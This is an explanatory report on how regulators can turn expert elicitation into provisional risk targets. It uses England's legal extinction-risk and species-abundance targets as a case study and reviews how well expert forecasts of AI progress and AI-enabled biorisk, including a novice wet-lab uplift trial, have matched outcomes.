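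|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Middle value | 0.5% | Yes |
| Geometric mean | Fifth root of 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 × 10 | 0.79% | Yes |
| Trimmed mean | Average without the highest and lowest values | 0.93% | Yes |
| Mean | Sum divided by five | 2.58% | No |

The median limits the influence of extreme answers, which is why Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) use it in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The median would still be 0.5% if the most worried expert said 50%. This protects against a careless or dishonest answer, but it also ignores an expert who has noticed something the others missed. Dalkey points out that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half the panel.

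The geometric mean suits estimates that differ by factors instead of fixed amounts. If each expert is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the geometric mean cancels those errors. But it is very sensitive to tiny estimates. If the lowest estimate were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the result would fall from 0.79% to 0.31%, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero. It also falls closer to the smaller number when experts disagree sharply. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives the example of 0.01 and 0.99, which have an arithmetic mean of 0.5 but a geometric mean of about 0.1.

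The mean has the clearest justification in probability theory. If the regulator thinks that one of the five experts is right and has no reason to favor any of them, the chance of an incident is exactly the mean, 2.58%. The mean is also the right figure for calculating expected damage. However, one expert's estimate makes up more than three-quarters of the total. If that expert had said 2% instead of 10%, the mean would have been 0.98%, which is within the limit.

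For a limit on severe harm, the mean is usually the better choice because it keeps a minority's serious warning in the result. The regulator should also publish the median so that readers can see how much the result depends on one person. It must choose the rule before seeing any estimates, because choosing afterwards would here amount to choosing whether the agents pass. For the same reason, it should decide in advance when it may exclude an expert. Excluding the expert who answered 10% would lower the mean to 0.73%.

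Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can produce a range that all of them consider very unlikely. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged range is 5 to 6. Cooke and colleagues call this a common and rather severe mistake, and recommend averaging the full probability distributions, which here would spread the probability over both ranges. Hemming and colleagues averaged the ends and their groups' ranges were only slightly too narrow, but 13 questions are not much of a test. Ranges combined by averaging the ends failed a 5% calibration test in 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed in 2017. Averaging the distributions is safer, even though the resulting range will be wider and less convenient for a regulator.

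### Where panels go wrong

Overconfidence is the best-documented failure of expert judgement, so a regulator that takes experts' ranges at face value will usually underestimate how wrong its starting value could be. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* also cites evidence that more confident individuals are no more accurate on average.

A briefing pack can anchor a panel's estimates, for example by opening with the rate from AISI's July test. Hemming and colleagues gave participants past data only where needed to clarify a question. Their participants also stuck closely to their first answers, typically changing only three of 13 best estimates.

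Panels also fail when their members share the same training and sources. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) explains that it preserves a bias everyone shares, and that the apparent agreement can make people more confident in that bias. The correction for repeated test runs also applies to experts. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.5, ten experts count as about 1.8 independent ones, and a hundred still count as fewer than two. Adding a specialist who uses different evidence, such as an insurer with claims data, would help more than adding ten more researchers who have read the same reports.

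Tiny probabilities are hard to judge and almost impossible to check. Few people have experience that would help them distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 10,000. Rowe and Wright recommend asking for frequencies, for example "in how many of 10,000 years like this one would it happen?" This makes the question clearer but adds no evidence. An expert whose 90% ranges are reliable on test questions may still be wrong by a factor of 100 about an event far outside those ranges. For such events, the spread of the panel's estimates may be more informative than their average.

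Experts' preferences may also influence their estimates. A developer's employee may prefer a low figure that avoids new rules, while a campaigner may prefer a high one that leads to them. Either may give a biased estimate without being dishonest, since feelings about an outcome can affect how likely it seems. In a Delphi experiment, Rowe and Wright (1996) recorded how desirable panellists found each outcome, which allows a check for this bias. Scoring experts on test questions discourages exaggeration on those questions, but does little to discourage it in an estimate that nobody will ever be able to check.

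The panel should therefore estimate only facts, such as how often agents will cause serious damage, and leave others to set the risk tolerance. A question such as "What would be a safe rate of unauthorised actions?" combines the two, and nobody could tell from the answers whether the experts disagreed about how agents will behave or about how much risk is acceptable.

### From estimates to a provisional target

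As with trend scenarios, the regulator compares estimates of the indicator with and without further action. Suppose the panel puts the current rate at 8 per 1,000 runs, with an 80% range of 3 to 20, and the rate after developers install a monitor at 2, with a range of 1 to 6. A target of 4 falls between the two best estimates but inside both ranges, so agents may already meet it without the monitor, or may still miss it with the monitor.

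A target this uncertain should be provisional, and the regulator should publish the panel's ranges with it. After the first year, the regulator can check each expert's estimates against the logs and use the results to help set the weights for the next panel.

### False authority and hidden estimates

Panel estimates can also be falsely precise. Once "2.58%" appears in an official document, readers may forget that it came from five people whose answers differed by a factor of 100. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* says that Delphi supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". According to Cooke and colleagues, the US Defense Intelligence Agency adopted experts' numerical probabilities in 1976 and dropped them a few years later because nobody had validated them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray,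 Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives figures based partly on a nine-expert panel but advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

A decision made without numbers still relies on unstated estimates. Suppose a regulator is considering an agent that would bring £50 million a year in benefits but could cause a £10 billion disaster. If it approves the agent because the benefits outweigh the risk, it is implicitly assuming that the yearly chance of disaster is below 0.5%. Dalkey described how analysts leave whatever they cannot measure to a final step called "interpretation of results", where judgement is given flattering names such as wisdom and insight. Murray, Barrett and colleagues add that a forecast of a "significant" increase in risk is hard to prove wrong, whereas a forecast of a tenfold increase in damage can be compared with what happens.

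This reply justifies writing the estimates down, but it doesn't make them accurate, and an explicit guess can still be worse than a cautious rule that needs no probability. The objection is strongest when a regulator publishes one precise figure and attaches a penalty to it, and much weaker when the regulator publishes the full range of estimates. In the five-expert example, an honest summary would be that estimates range from 0.1% to 10%, that three experts think the agents meet the 1% limit and two do not, and that the regulator's chosen rule puts the risk above the limit. The regulator could then demand stronger safeguards as a precaution, without claiming to know that the risk is 2.58%.

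## How England set a legal target for species extinction without a trend

England has a legal target to lower the extinction risk of its native species by 2042, and ministers set it when the indicator had only one data point. The Environment Act 2021 required the government to set at least one long-term biodiversity target, lasting 15 years or more, and a separate target for the abundance of species by 2030. Defra, the environment department, listed seven qualities a biodiversity target should have. One was "an existing baseline with a trend", so that officials could predict future change and choose an achievable target. Defra's *Biodiversity Terrestrial and Freshwater Targets* (2022) explains that the department had no trend to model for extinction risk, so it relied on experts' judgement of how species would respond to different policies.

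### A score with one value

The measure is the Red List Index, an international score that runs from 0, when every species is extinct in the country, to 1, when none is near extinction. Specialists first place each species in a category of extinction risk, and each category has a weight from 0 to 5. If n is the number of species in a category, w is its weight and N is the total number of species, then

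RLI = 1 − Σ(n × w) / (5 × N)

The table applies this to the official 2022 figures, which Defra publishes on its indicator website.

| Category | Weight | Share of species | Weight × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least Concern | 0 | 80.20% | 0 |
| Near Threatened | 1 | 5.98% | 5.98 |
| Vulnerable | 2 | 6.43% | 12.86 |
| Endangered | 3 | 3.66% | 10.97 |
| Critically Endangered | 4 | 1.95% | 7.80 |
| Extinct or possibly extinct | 5 | 1.78% | 8.90 |
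| Total | | 100% | 46.51 |

The highest possible total is 500, if every species were extinct. Dividing 46.51 by 500 gives 0.0930, so the index is 0.9070.

This single value combines 36 red lists published between 2008 and 2022, so it does not describe any one year. The lists cover 8,259 species and other groups of organisms (Wilkins, Wilson and Brown, 2022, *Outcome Indicator Framework for England's 25 Year Environment Plan*). Specialists will reassess each list every ten years. More frequent checks would find little, because few species change category quickly. In Finland, only 4.7% did so between 2000 and 2010.

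The lists also cover the whole of Great Britain, because England has few of its own. If a species died out in England but survived in Scotland, the index would not show the loss.

Defra considered simpler measures, such as the number of species in each category, but these could be misleading. For example, the number of Vulnerable species could fall because some had recovered or because some had become Endangered. The index avoids this problem because a species' score always rises when its extinction risk does.

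### What the experts thought achievable

Officials first used three "notional" targets to explore what was possible without committing the government to any of them. They assumed that 15% of species were threatened, meaning Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered. The lowest target was to stop that share from rising, the middle one to cut it by 7.5 percentage points, and the highest to cut it by all 15. Each also required that no more species become extinct. In the final index, only 12% of species were threatened, so a cut of 15 points would have been impossible.

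Experts from government agencies and universities then rated how achievable each target was by 2037. Defra gives one respondent as 12.5% of the total, which implies that only eight people answered. Three had low or no confidence that England could stop the decline, three had medium confidence and one was fully confident. Six of the eight had no confidence that it could meet the highest target, though respondents had only low to medium confidence in their own answers about that target.

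A larger group attended a workshop and marked on a sliding scale how ambitious the target should be. Most chose a point between the middle and highest notional targets, although most questionnaire respondents had little or no confidence in even the middle one.

Defra attributes the gap to two meanings of "feasible": what nature could do, and what politics, money and public attitudes would allow. The questions also differed. In the questionnaire, experts made a prediction, while on the sliding scale they chose what the government should aim for, which depends partly on values. The workshop result was therefore evidence of how ambitious the experts wanted the target to be, but not evidence that England could meet it.

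### Judging 253 species one at a time

Defra could not project the index from past data, so it turned to species specialists at Natural England, the government's conservation agency. More than 1,500 species were threatened or Near Threatened, too many to assess in the time available. Officials drew a random sample of 253 from six groups, including birds, plants and invertebrates. They left out species with less than 20% of their British range in England, because action in England alone might not save them.

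For each species, the specialists chose up to five actions most likely to help it, then judged whether its category would change and in which decade. They did not know which policy scenario each action belonged to. A colleague later assigned each species to the least ambitious scenario that included all its chosen actions. This made it harder for the specialists to favour a scenario they liked.

The three scenarios were cumulative. Scenario 2 included more habitat creation, restoration and management. Scenario 3 added research, monitoring and measures for individual species, such as reintroductions. Scenario 4 added changes that the government controls less directly, including less harmful farming and lower air pollution. Scenario 1, which extended existing trends for other targets, was missing because this target had no trend to extend. Defra therefore had no estimate of what would happen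 without extra effort, only estimates of what that effort might achieve.

Officials converted the judgements into category changes and recalculated the index for each decade.

| Scenario | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | Change, 2020 to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: more habitat work | 0.9126 | 0.9115 | 0.9118 | 0.9120 | −0.1% |
| 3: plus targeted help for species | 0.9126 | 0.9138 | 0.9201 | 0.9219 | +0.8% |
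| 4: plus wider policy changes | 0.9126 | 0.9158 | 0.9354 | 0.9400 | +2.5% |

These paths are probably too optimistic. The specialists assumed full funding and no obstacles to delivery. They could answer that a recovery was "probable/possible", so a species with a modest chance of recovery could count the same as one almost certain to recover. Unlike the panels in the elicitation protocols described earlier, they gave no probabilities or ranges, so the paths come without a margin of error.

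The method also left out Least Concern species that might become threatened, although some are already declining. Scenario 3's gain in the final index by 2040 would equal about 310 one-category improvements. That gain would disappear if the same number of Least Concern species, under 5% of the roughly 6,600, slipped to Near Threatened.

Defra's scientific advisers had noticed the problem before the analysis was finished. Defra's *Biodiversity Targets Advisory Group (BTAG) Minutes* (2021) record their concern that the method "creates too optimistic a target". Officials agreed to look for ways to address this. The analysis also counted species with unknown prospects as unchanged, an assumption that worked in the opposite direction.

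### Why a large recovery barely moved the index

Under Scenario 4, the specialists expected 188 of the 253 sampled species (74%) to eventually recover at least partly. More than 60% would improve by 2040, but the index would rise by only 2.5% by then and by about 3% after 2050.

Simple arithmetic explains the difference. About a fifth of the species in the calculation were threatened or Near Threatened. If 60% of that fifth each improve by one category, which is one-fifth of the scale, the index rises by

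0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.024

This is close to the 0.023 that the specialists' judgements produced. The other four-fifths of species already have the best possible score, which keeps the index near 1 whatever happens to the rest.

In 2020 the sample's index was 0.0874 below its maximum, and Scenario 4 would close about 26% of that gap by 2040. A target to cut the extinction-risk score by a quarter sounds far more ambitious than a target to raise the index by 2.5%, though both describe the same change. An index of AI incidents that averaged a few serious failures with thousands of harmless runs would have the same weakness.

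The conversion also shows that, even with full funding and extensive policy changes, England would miss the least ambitious end of the range that most workshop participants wanted. Defra calculated that the middle notional target would raise the index by about 3.3 percentage points and the highest by 5.7. Scenario 4, which assumes that funding and those changes, would raise it by only 2.3 points by 2040 and 2.9 after 2050.

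### What became law

*The Environmental Targets (Biodiversity) (England) Regulations 2023* (2023) require the extinction risk of the listed species to be lower in 2042 than in 2022, but ministers did not specify by how much. The government meets the target if the index is above 0.9070 when calculated with the same method and species. It must report the result by 1 July 2043.

In principle, almost any improvement would be enough to meet the target. With 8,259 species and a maximum weight of 5, moving one species down one risk category raises the index by 1/41,295, or about 0.00002. The unrounded 2022 index is just below 0.9070, and a net improvement of that size would lift it above that figure. If officials rounded the 2042 result to four decimal places, they would need three such improvements.

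If the specialists were right, the target still requires real effort, because the index would fall slightly under Scenario 2, so habitat work alone would not be enough. The missing no-action scenario would presumably have been worse. But a tiny gain would satisfy the law as fully as the much larger one that Scenario 4 suggests is possible.

Defra called it "problematic" to set a percentage because a small rise in the index can represent a lot of conservation work. Wilkins and colleagues calculate that halving the number of threatened species would raise the index by only 2.8%. This is a weak reason to leave the number out, since Defra could have explained it carefully or expressed it as a share of the gap between the index and 1. In the public consultation, the conservation charity PTES objected that the proposal named no level of improvement and had no interim milestones. It asked for a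 cut in extinction risk of at least 30% by 2042. If that means closing 30% of the gap, it is slightly more than Scenario 4 would achieve by 2040.

A better argument for leaving out the amount is that the baseline was still changing. The preliminary index for all assessed species was 0.9175. Within months, Natural England revised the species list and the treatment of extinct species, which lowered the index to 0.9070. This drop of 0.0105 exceeded the gain expected from Scenario 3 over 20 years, though no species had become rarer. If ministers had set a fixed target of 0.92 from the preliminary figure, it would have required a rise of 0.0025 before the revision and 0.013 after it.

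Setting only a direction meant ministers didn't have to guess an amount, but the target has no rule for adding one when better data are available. They could instead have set a provisional amount, to be reviewed once the first full reassessment is complete in 2032.

### The abundance targets, which had a trend

The government had much better data on species abundance, the number of individuals of each species. Its abundance index averages population changes across more than 1,000 species, with some records going back to 1970. Because a trend was available, ministers set numerical tests. The index must be at least as high in 2030 as in 2029, to show that the decline has stopped. In 2042, it must be higher than in 2022 and at least 10% higher than in 2030.

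The 10% had some basis in a projection. Henly and Henrys (2024), in *Review of Evidence*, report an estimate that reversing the decline would take a rise of about 9.7% between 2030 and 2042. But the 2030 starting level is a forecast, and the government doesn't have to report on the actual level until April 2032.

Because the target is a percentage rise from an unknown 2030 level, a worse decline before 2030 lowers the number that the index must reach in 2042. If the index is 100 in 2022 and falls to 95 by 2030, a 10% rise means reaching 104.5. If it falls to 80, a 10% rise means reaching only 88, which would leave wildlife scarcer than in 2022.

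The version that went to public consultation had only the 10% requirement. The law added the comparison with 2022, which prevents this outcome. If the 2030 index is below about 91, the 2022 level is the harder test. A regulator that sets a percentage cut in AI incidents from a future baseline would need a similar fixed limit, or a bad year just before the baseline would make the target easier to meet.

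### What the official review found

The Office for Environmental Protection (OEP), the public watchdog that monitors the government's environmental targets, commissioned Henly and Henrys's review from the UK Centre for Ecology and Hydrology. The centre had helped produce Defra's evidence and had developed the method behind the abundance index, so it was partly reviewing its own work. An independent panel checked the review.

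Most of its findings concern abundance. Defra's analysis extended recent declines to 2022 without allowing for error in that projection. Much of the modelling used an early version of the index with 670 species, while the final legal list has 1,195. Defra also assumed that new farm conservation schemes would work like earlier ones, and that other pressures such as climate change would keep having about the same effect. The habitat and farming models left out the delay between policy decisions and wildlife recovery.

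Henly and Henrys accept that gaps in the data made many of these assumptions unavoidable. They recommend rerunning the models with the final species list, testing how much each assumption affects the results, and repeating the exercise as data arrive. The trend gave Defra a starting slope, but Defra still had to rely on assumptions to estimate the effect of future policies.

The review also warns against managing the index instead of nature. The legal list has few marine species and many generalists, which can live in a range of habitats, so conservation work on farmland may raise the index more than work on rare habitats or at sea. The review concludes that the targets were "ambitious yet likely achievable". Of the 28 organisations that answered the OEP's call for evidence, 64% were confident that England could meet the abundance targets if it acted quickly and on a large enough scale. Meeting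 that condition is most of the difficulty, so the review's conclusion is better evidence that the targets were possible than that England was likely to meet them.

The reviewers' main concern about the extinction index was that it used British lists for an English target. They did not test the specialists' judgements about the 253 species.

### Testing whether a decline has halted

Henly and Henrys also doubted that the abundance index could reliably detect a change between 2029 and 2030, because wildlife counts vary so much from year to year. Burns, Bradfer-Lawrence and Gregory (2025) investigated this for the OEP in *Exploring options to test a 'halt the decline' nature target*. They collected 16 ways to test whether a decline has stopped and simulated the one the law uses.

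Suppose the true change between the two years is d, and the measured change varies around it with a standard deviation of s. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a wrong verdict is

P(wrong) = Φ(−|d| / s)

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. The table applies this formula to the three levels of uncertainty that Burns and colleagues used.

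| True change in a year | s = 0.3% | s = 0.8% | s = 1.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5% up or down | 5% | 27% | 35% |
| 1% up or down | Under 0.1% | 11% | 22% |
| 2% up or down | Almost 0 | 0.6% | 6% |

The first row is the most troubling because a government that stops the decline exactly meets the legal requirement but will fail the test half the time. More precise counts would not help, because the measured change would still be equally likely to be above or below zero. The three values of s are illustrative, and Burns and colleagues recommend repeating the simulation with the real index's uncertainty.

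Each alternative has a drawback. Requiring 95% confidence that the index did not fall would wrongly result in a verdict of failure about 19 times in 20 if the true change were zero. Treating small changes as no change would avoid most of those errors but could allow a slow decline to continue. Official wild bird statistics, for example, class a fall of up to 1.14% a year as "little change", and at that rate a population would lose about 11% in ten years. Burns and colleagues argue that society should decide the acceptable balance between false alarms and missed declines, and they don't recommend a single test.

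Most of the nine analysts who reviewed the work thought that comparing two values was not enough. The most popular alternative was to estimate the probability that the index had stopped falling. Several also pointed out that the last value in a smoothed series is the least certain. Officials will judge the target in 2032 using the 2030 value, but adding the 2031 data could later change that value and reverse the verdict. Waiting one more year, or requiring the index to pass the test in each of several years, would reduce this risk.

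### Progress by the end of 2026

According to Defra's *Indicators of species abundance in England* (2026), the index fell by about 40% between 1970 and 2024, and by about 7% between 2019 and 2024. In the technical annex, Defra estimates that it fell by roughly 4% from 2023 to 2024 alone, partly because unusual weather was especially bad for butterflies and bumblebees. A swing of that size could decide the 2030 test. If 2029 had a bad summer and 2030 an ordinary one, the index might rise even though the long decline continued. Smoothing reduces these swings, but Defra has not yet chosen between two levels of it.

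In January 2026, the OEP judged the government to be largely off track on its environmental commitments, including the legally binding biodiversity targets (OEP, 2026). Of the 13 targets under the Act, three were largely on track, five partially on track and five largely off track, according to CIEEM's *OEP report says Government largely off-track on Environment Act targets*. The OEP will publish its next assessment in mid-January 2027.

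Nobody can yet say whether extinction risk is rising or falling by the legal measure, because the index still has only its 2022 value. The government is relying on actions it can count sooner. Its *Statutory species targets Environment Act target delivery plan* (2025) sets interim targets for 2030, such as restoring or creating 250,000 hectares of wildlife-rich habitat and doubling the number of farms that provide enough food and shelter for wildlife all year. The government acknowledges that these actions alone will not be enough. Nearly three years after the extinction target became law, officials were still developing a tool to project the index. They expect to update the index partially in 2027 and fully for the first time in 2032, halfway to the deadline.

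## How accurate expert estimates of AI risk and progress have been

Some expert estimates about AI can already be compared with what happened, unlike those about England's species. Most forecasters expected AI's test scores to rise more slowly than they did. But when researchers measured how much AI helped people in a laboratory, it helped less than most forecasters had expected.

### An estimate of 0.3% a year

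The largest survey of expert views on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

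The participants then repeated the estimate for 13 hypothetical advances in AI. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists by early 2026 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why experiments go wrong. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

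The experts therefore expected safeguards to remove almost 90% of the added risk. This figure is a judgement rather than a measurement. The scenario also assumed that developers kept the most capable models closed, so the figure is a poor guide to models that anyone can download and modify.

The 0.3% that the institute calls a baseline is a starting value that the same experts estimated rather than observed. One of the conditions they considered was AI matching the top virologists. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

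It might seem to follow that the risk is now 1.5%. Let q be the chance that an expert gave to AI passing the test by early 2026, and r the expert's estimate of the risk if it didn't. If the expert's estimates are consistent, then

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r can't be negative, q can't be more than 0.3/1.5, or 20%. An expert who gave both figures must have thought an early pass unlikely, and should have raised their estimate towards 1.5% when it happened. But when the institute surveyed another panel months after o3's result, the median was 0.3% again. The comparison isn't exact, because that panel had a different mix of people and was asked a slightly broader question, which also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. People may also revise their estimates less than they said they would, or come to see a test as a weaker sign of danger once a model has passed it. A regulator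 should therefore ask its panel again when a condition comes true, instead of switching to the conditional figure.

### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, a non-profit called Active Site tested directly whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working alone on tasks that model how to build a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks.

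The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts, with biosecurity experts and virologists. The table shows each group's median forecast.

| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
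|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between 8% and 30% | Between 16% and 40% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecast of 12% for the internet group was not clearly wrong, because with so few successes, a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 15% could have produced the result. For the AI group the range is about 1% to 13%, far below the forecast of 27%. The forecasters' clearest mistake was therefore overestimating how often people with AI would succeed. The trial's designers also overestimated this, as they had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

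Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest from the results. Their largest error was expecting 30% of novices to succeed without AI. They expected AI to raise that rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters expected it to double the rate, so the superforecasters' advantage was in judging how hard the tasks were. The gap between the groups is also uncertain, because none of the direct comparisons between them was statistically significant, although the order in the table held in more than 75% of random resamples of the forecasters.

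Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters saw the results and estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak again. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. These changes are small for such a surprising result, but not unreasonable, because the risk depends not only on whether beginners can do the laboratory work but also on who would try to cause an outbreak, how they would get materials, and whether anyone would stop them.

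### What one trial of mid-2025 models can show

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn many beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help. The main result compares four successes with five, and the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates is 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

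Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of them completed the cell culture task, compared with 55% of those without it. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

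The models may explain part of the disappointing outcome. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task required people to choose the right materials on a computer before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right ones, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part could have been as high as 41%, not 21%. Models often gave bad advice at this stage, and the researchers found that 2026 models no longer make those mistakes. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger effect.

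Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the trial a "snapshot of mid-2025 AI capabilities". Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial also covers only one kind of threat. The participants were beginners who received their materials and equipment and never had to combine the tasks into a single project. The trial provides no direct evidence of how much AI would help a team of trained biologists.

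One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), argued that the trial was informative partly because it helped establish a baseline for beginners' ability, which had been a major point of disagreement. The trial cost $1.9 million, and the organiser proposed running one about every six months, with forecasts recorded in advance. Developers would rely on quicker tests between trials. This would work only if developers could still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which they can't do once people have downloaded the model.

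### Test scores rose faster than most people expected

Forecasts of AI capabilities show the opposite error. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 experts and superforecasters, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* includes four of these on AI, three about test scores and one about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. They had given AI's gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 only 2.3% and 8.6%, respectively.

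In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) found the same pattern in forecasts covering the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Progress these leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

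Some of Todd's figures come from an ongoing survey that he joined in August 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The table compares this and other forecasts with the outcomes.

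| Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem like the Millennium problems in about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Todd, more optimistic than most of the panel | 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, well above the panel's average | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
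| Most of the panel | AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

These misses are not independent, because AI progress sped up after 2024 and anyone who expected the older, slower trend to return would have been wrong about most of the tests at once. Todd gives this as a main reason for his own errors. The table is therefore strong evidence that forecasters misjudged one acceleration, but weaker evidence that they will always underestimate progress.

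Another group of forecasters did much better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people, mostly early in their careers and already expecting rapid progress. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were slightly too high for a programming test (88% against a result of 81%), too low for a test of computer use (60% against 73%) and much too low for a test of hacking skills (62% against 82%). A regulator that chose its panel only from people with the best general forecasting records might have got worse estimates than these volunteers gave.

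In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better across all 38 questions than a formula that extended the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than most individual forecasts, but it didn't beat the formula either. If an indicator has a usable time series, a panel's forecast should therefore appear beside a trend line, and the panel should have to explain any difference.

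### Why the errors point in different directions

Tests measure what a model can do when someone asks a clear question and knows how to judge the answer. In the laboratory, beginners had to work out what to ask, notice when the answer was wrong and do the work by hand. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for the models to examine, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. During the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced.

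Beginners gain far more from AI when the task stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that beginners with AI outperformed beginners with only the internet on biology tests, and even experts. Someone who predicted laboratory success from those scores would have expected a large effect in the trial too.

Forecasters made opposite errors even on the same subject. The 421 people in the Epoch AI study gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025. OpenAI did raise it, so by that measure they underestimated the risk. But the rating is a developer's judgement of what a model can do, while the trial counted people who succeeded.

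Forecasters have also underestimated some real-world changes, so the divide between tests and the real world does not fully explain their errors. The same 421 people expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined annualised revenue at the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. But they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did. Most forecasters in Todd's review correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment so far. Revenue can change within months because it depends on what people will pay for, whereas laboratory skill and whole economies change more slowly. Epoch AI adds that forecasters had less good data on real-world effects than on test scores.

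A safety target often combines an estimate of AI progress with an estimate of risk. A regulator that had adopted the 2025 biosecurity panel's views would have planned for AI to pass the virology test after 2030, and would have treated a pass as a fivefold increase in the risk of an epidemic. The date was about five years too late, and the fivefold increase now looks too high for the models that first passed.

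These errors don't cancel out, because being ready too late is a different problem from expecting too much harm, so the regulator should forecast test scores and harm separately. It can schedule safeguards for the fast end of the range of score forecasts, and use trials to correct its estimate of how much harm a given score implies. After a reassuring trial, it should lower only its estimate of harm, because the result gives no reason to think the next models will arrive later.

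### Why nobody can check 0.3% by waiting

An event with a yearly probability of 0.3% happens on average once every 333 years. If the risk stays constant, the earlier formula for clean test runs also gives the chance of many years in a row without an epidemic. The table applies it to four estimates from the panels.

| Yearly risk | Chance of no epidemic in 10 years | Chance of no epidemic in 100 years |
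|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 99.95% | 99.5% |
| 0.3% | 97% | 74% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% |
| 1.5% | 86% | 22% |

Ten quiet years are the most likely result in every row, so observing them would do little to show which row is right. Someone who initially thought 0.3% and 1.5% equally plausible would end the decade 53% confident in the lower figure. It would take almost 250 quiet years for the odds to reach 20 to 1 in favour of 0.3%. By then the estimate would be useless, because it describes the models, safeguards and attackers of 2028.

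An epidemic would be much more informative, but it would come too late to help, and experts might not agree that people had caused it. The organizers of the 2022 tournament had to plan for such disagreement when they asked about diseases that escape from laboratories. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute explain that a panel would estimate the chance that each outbreak came from a laboratory, and a 30% chance would count as 0.3 of an event, so the forecasts would be checked against another expert estimate.

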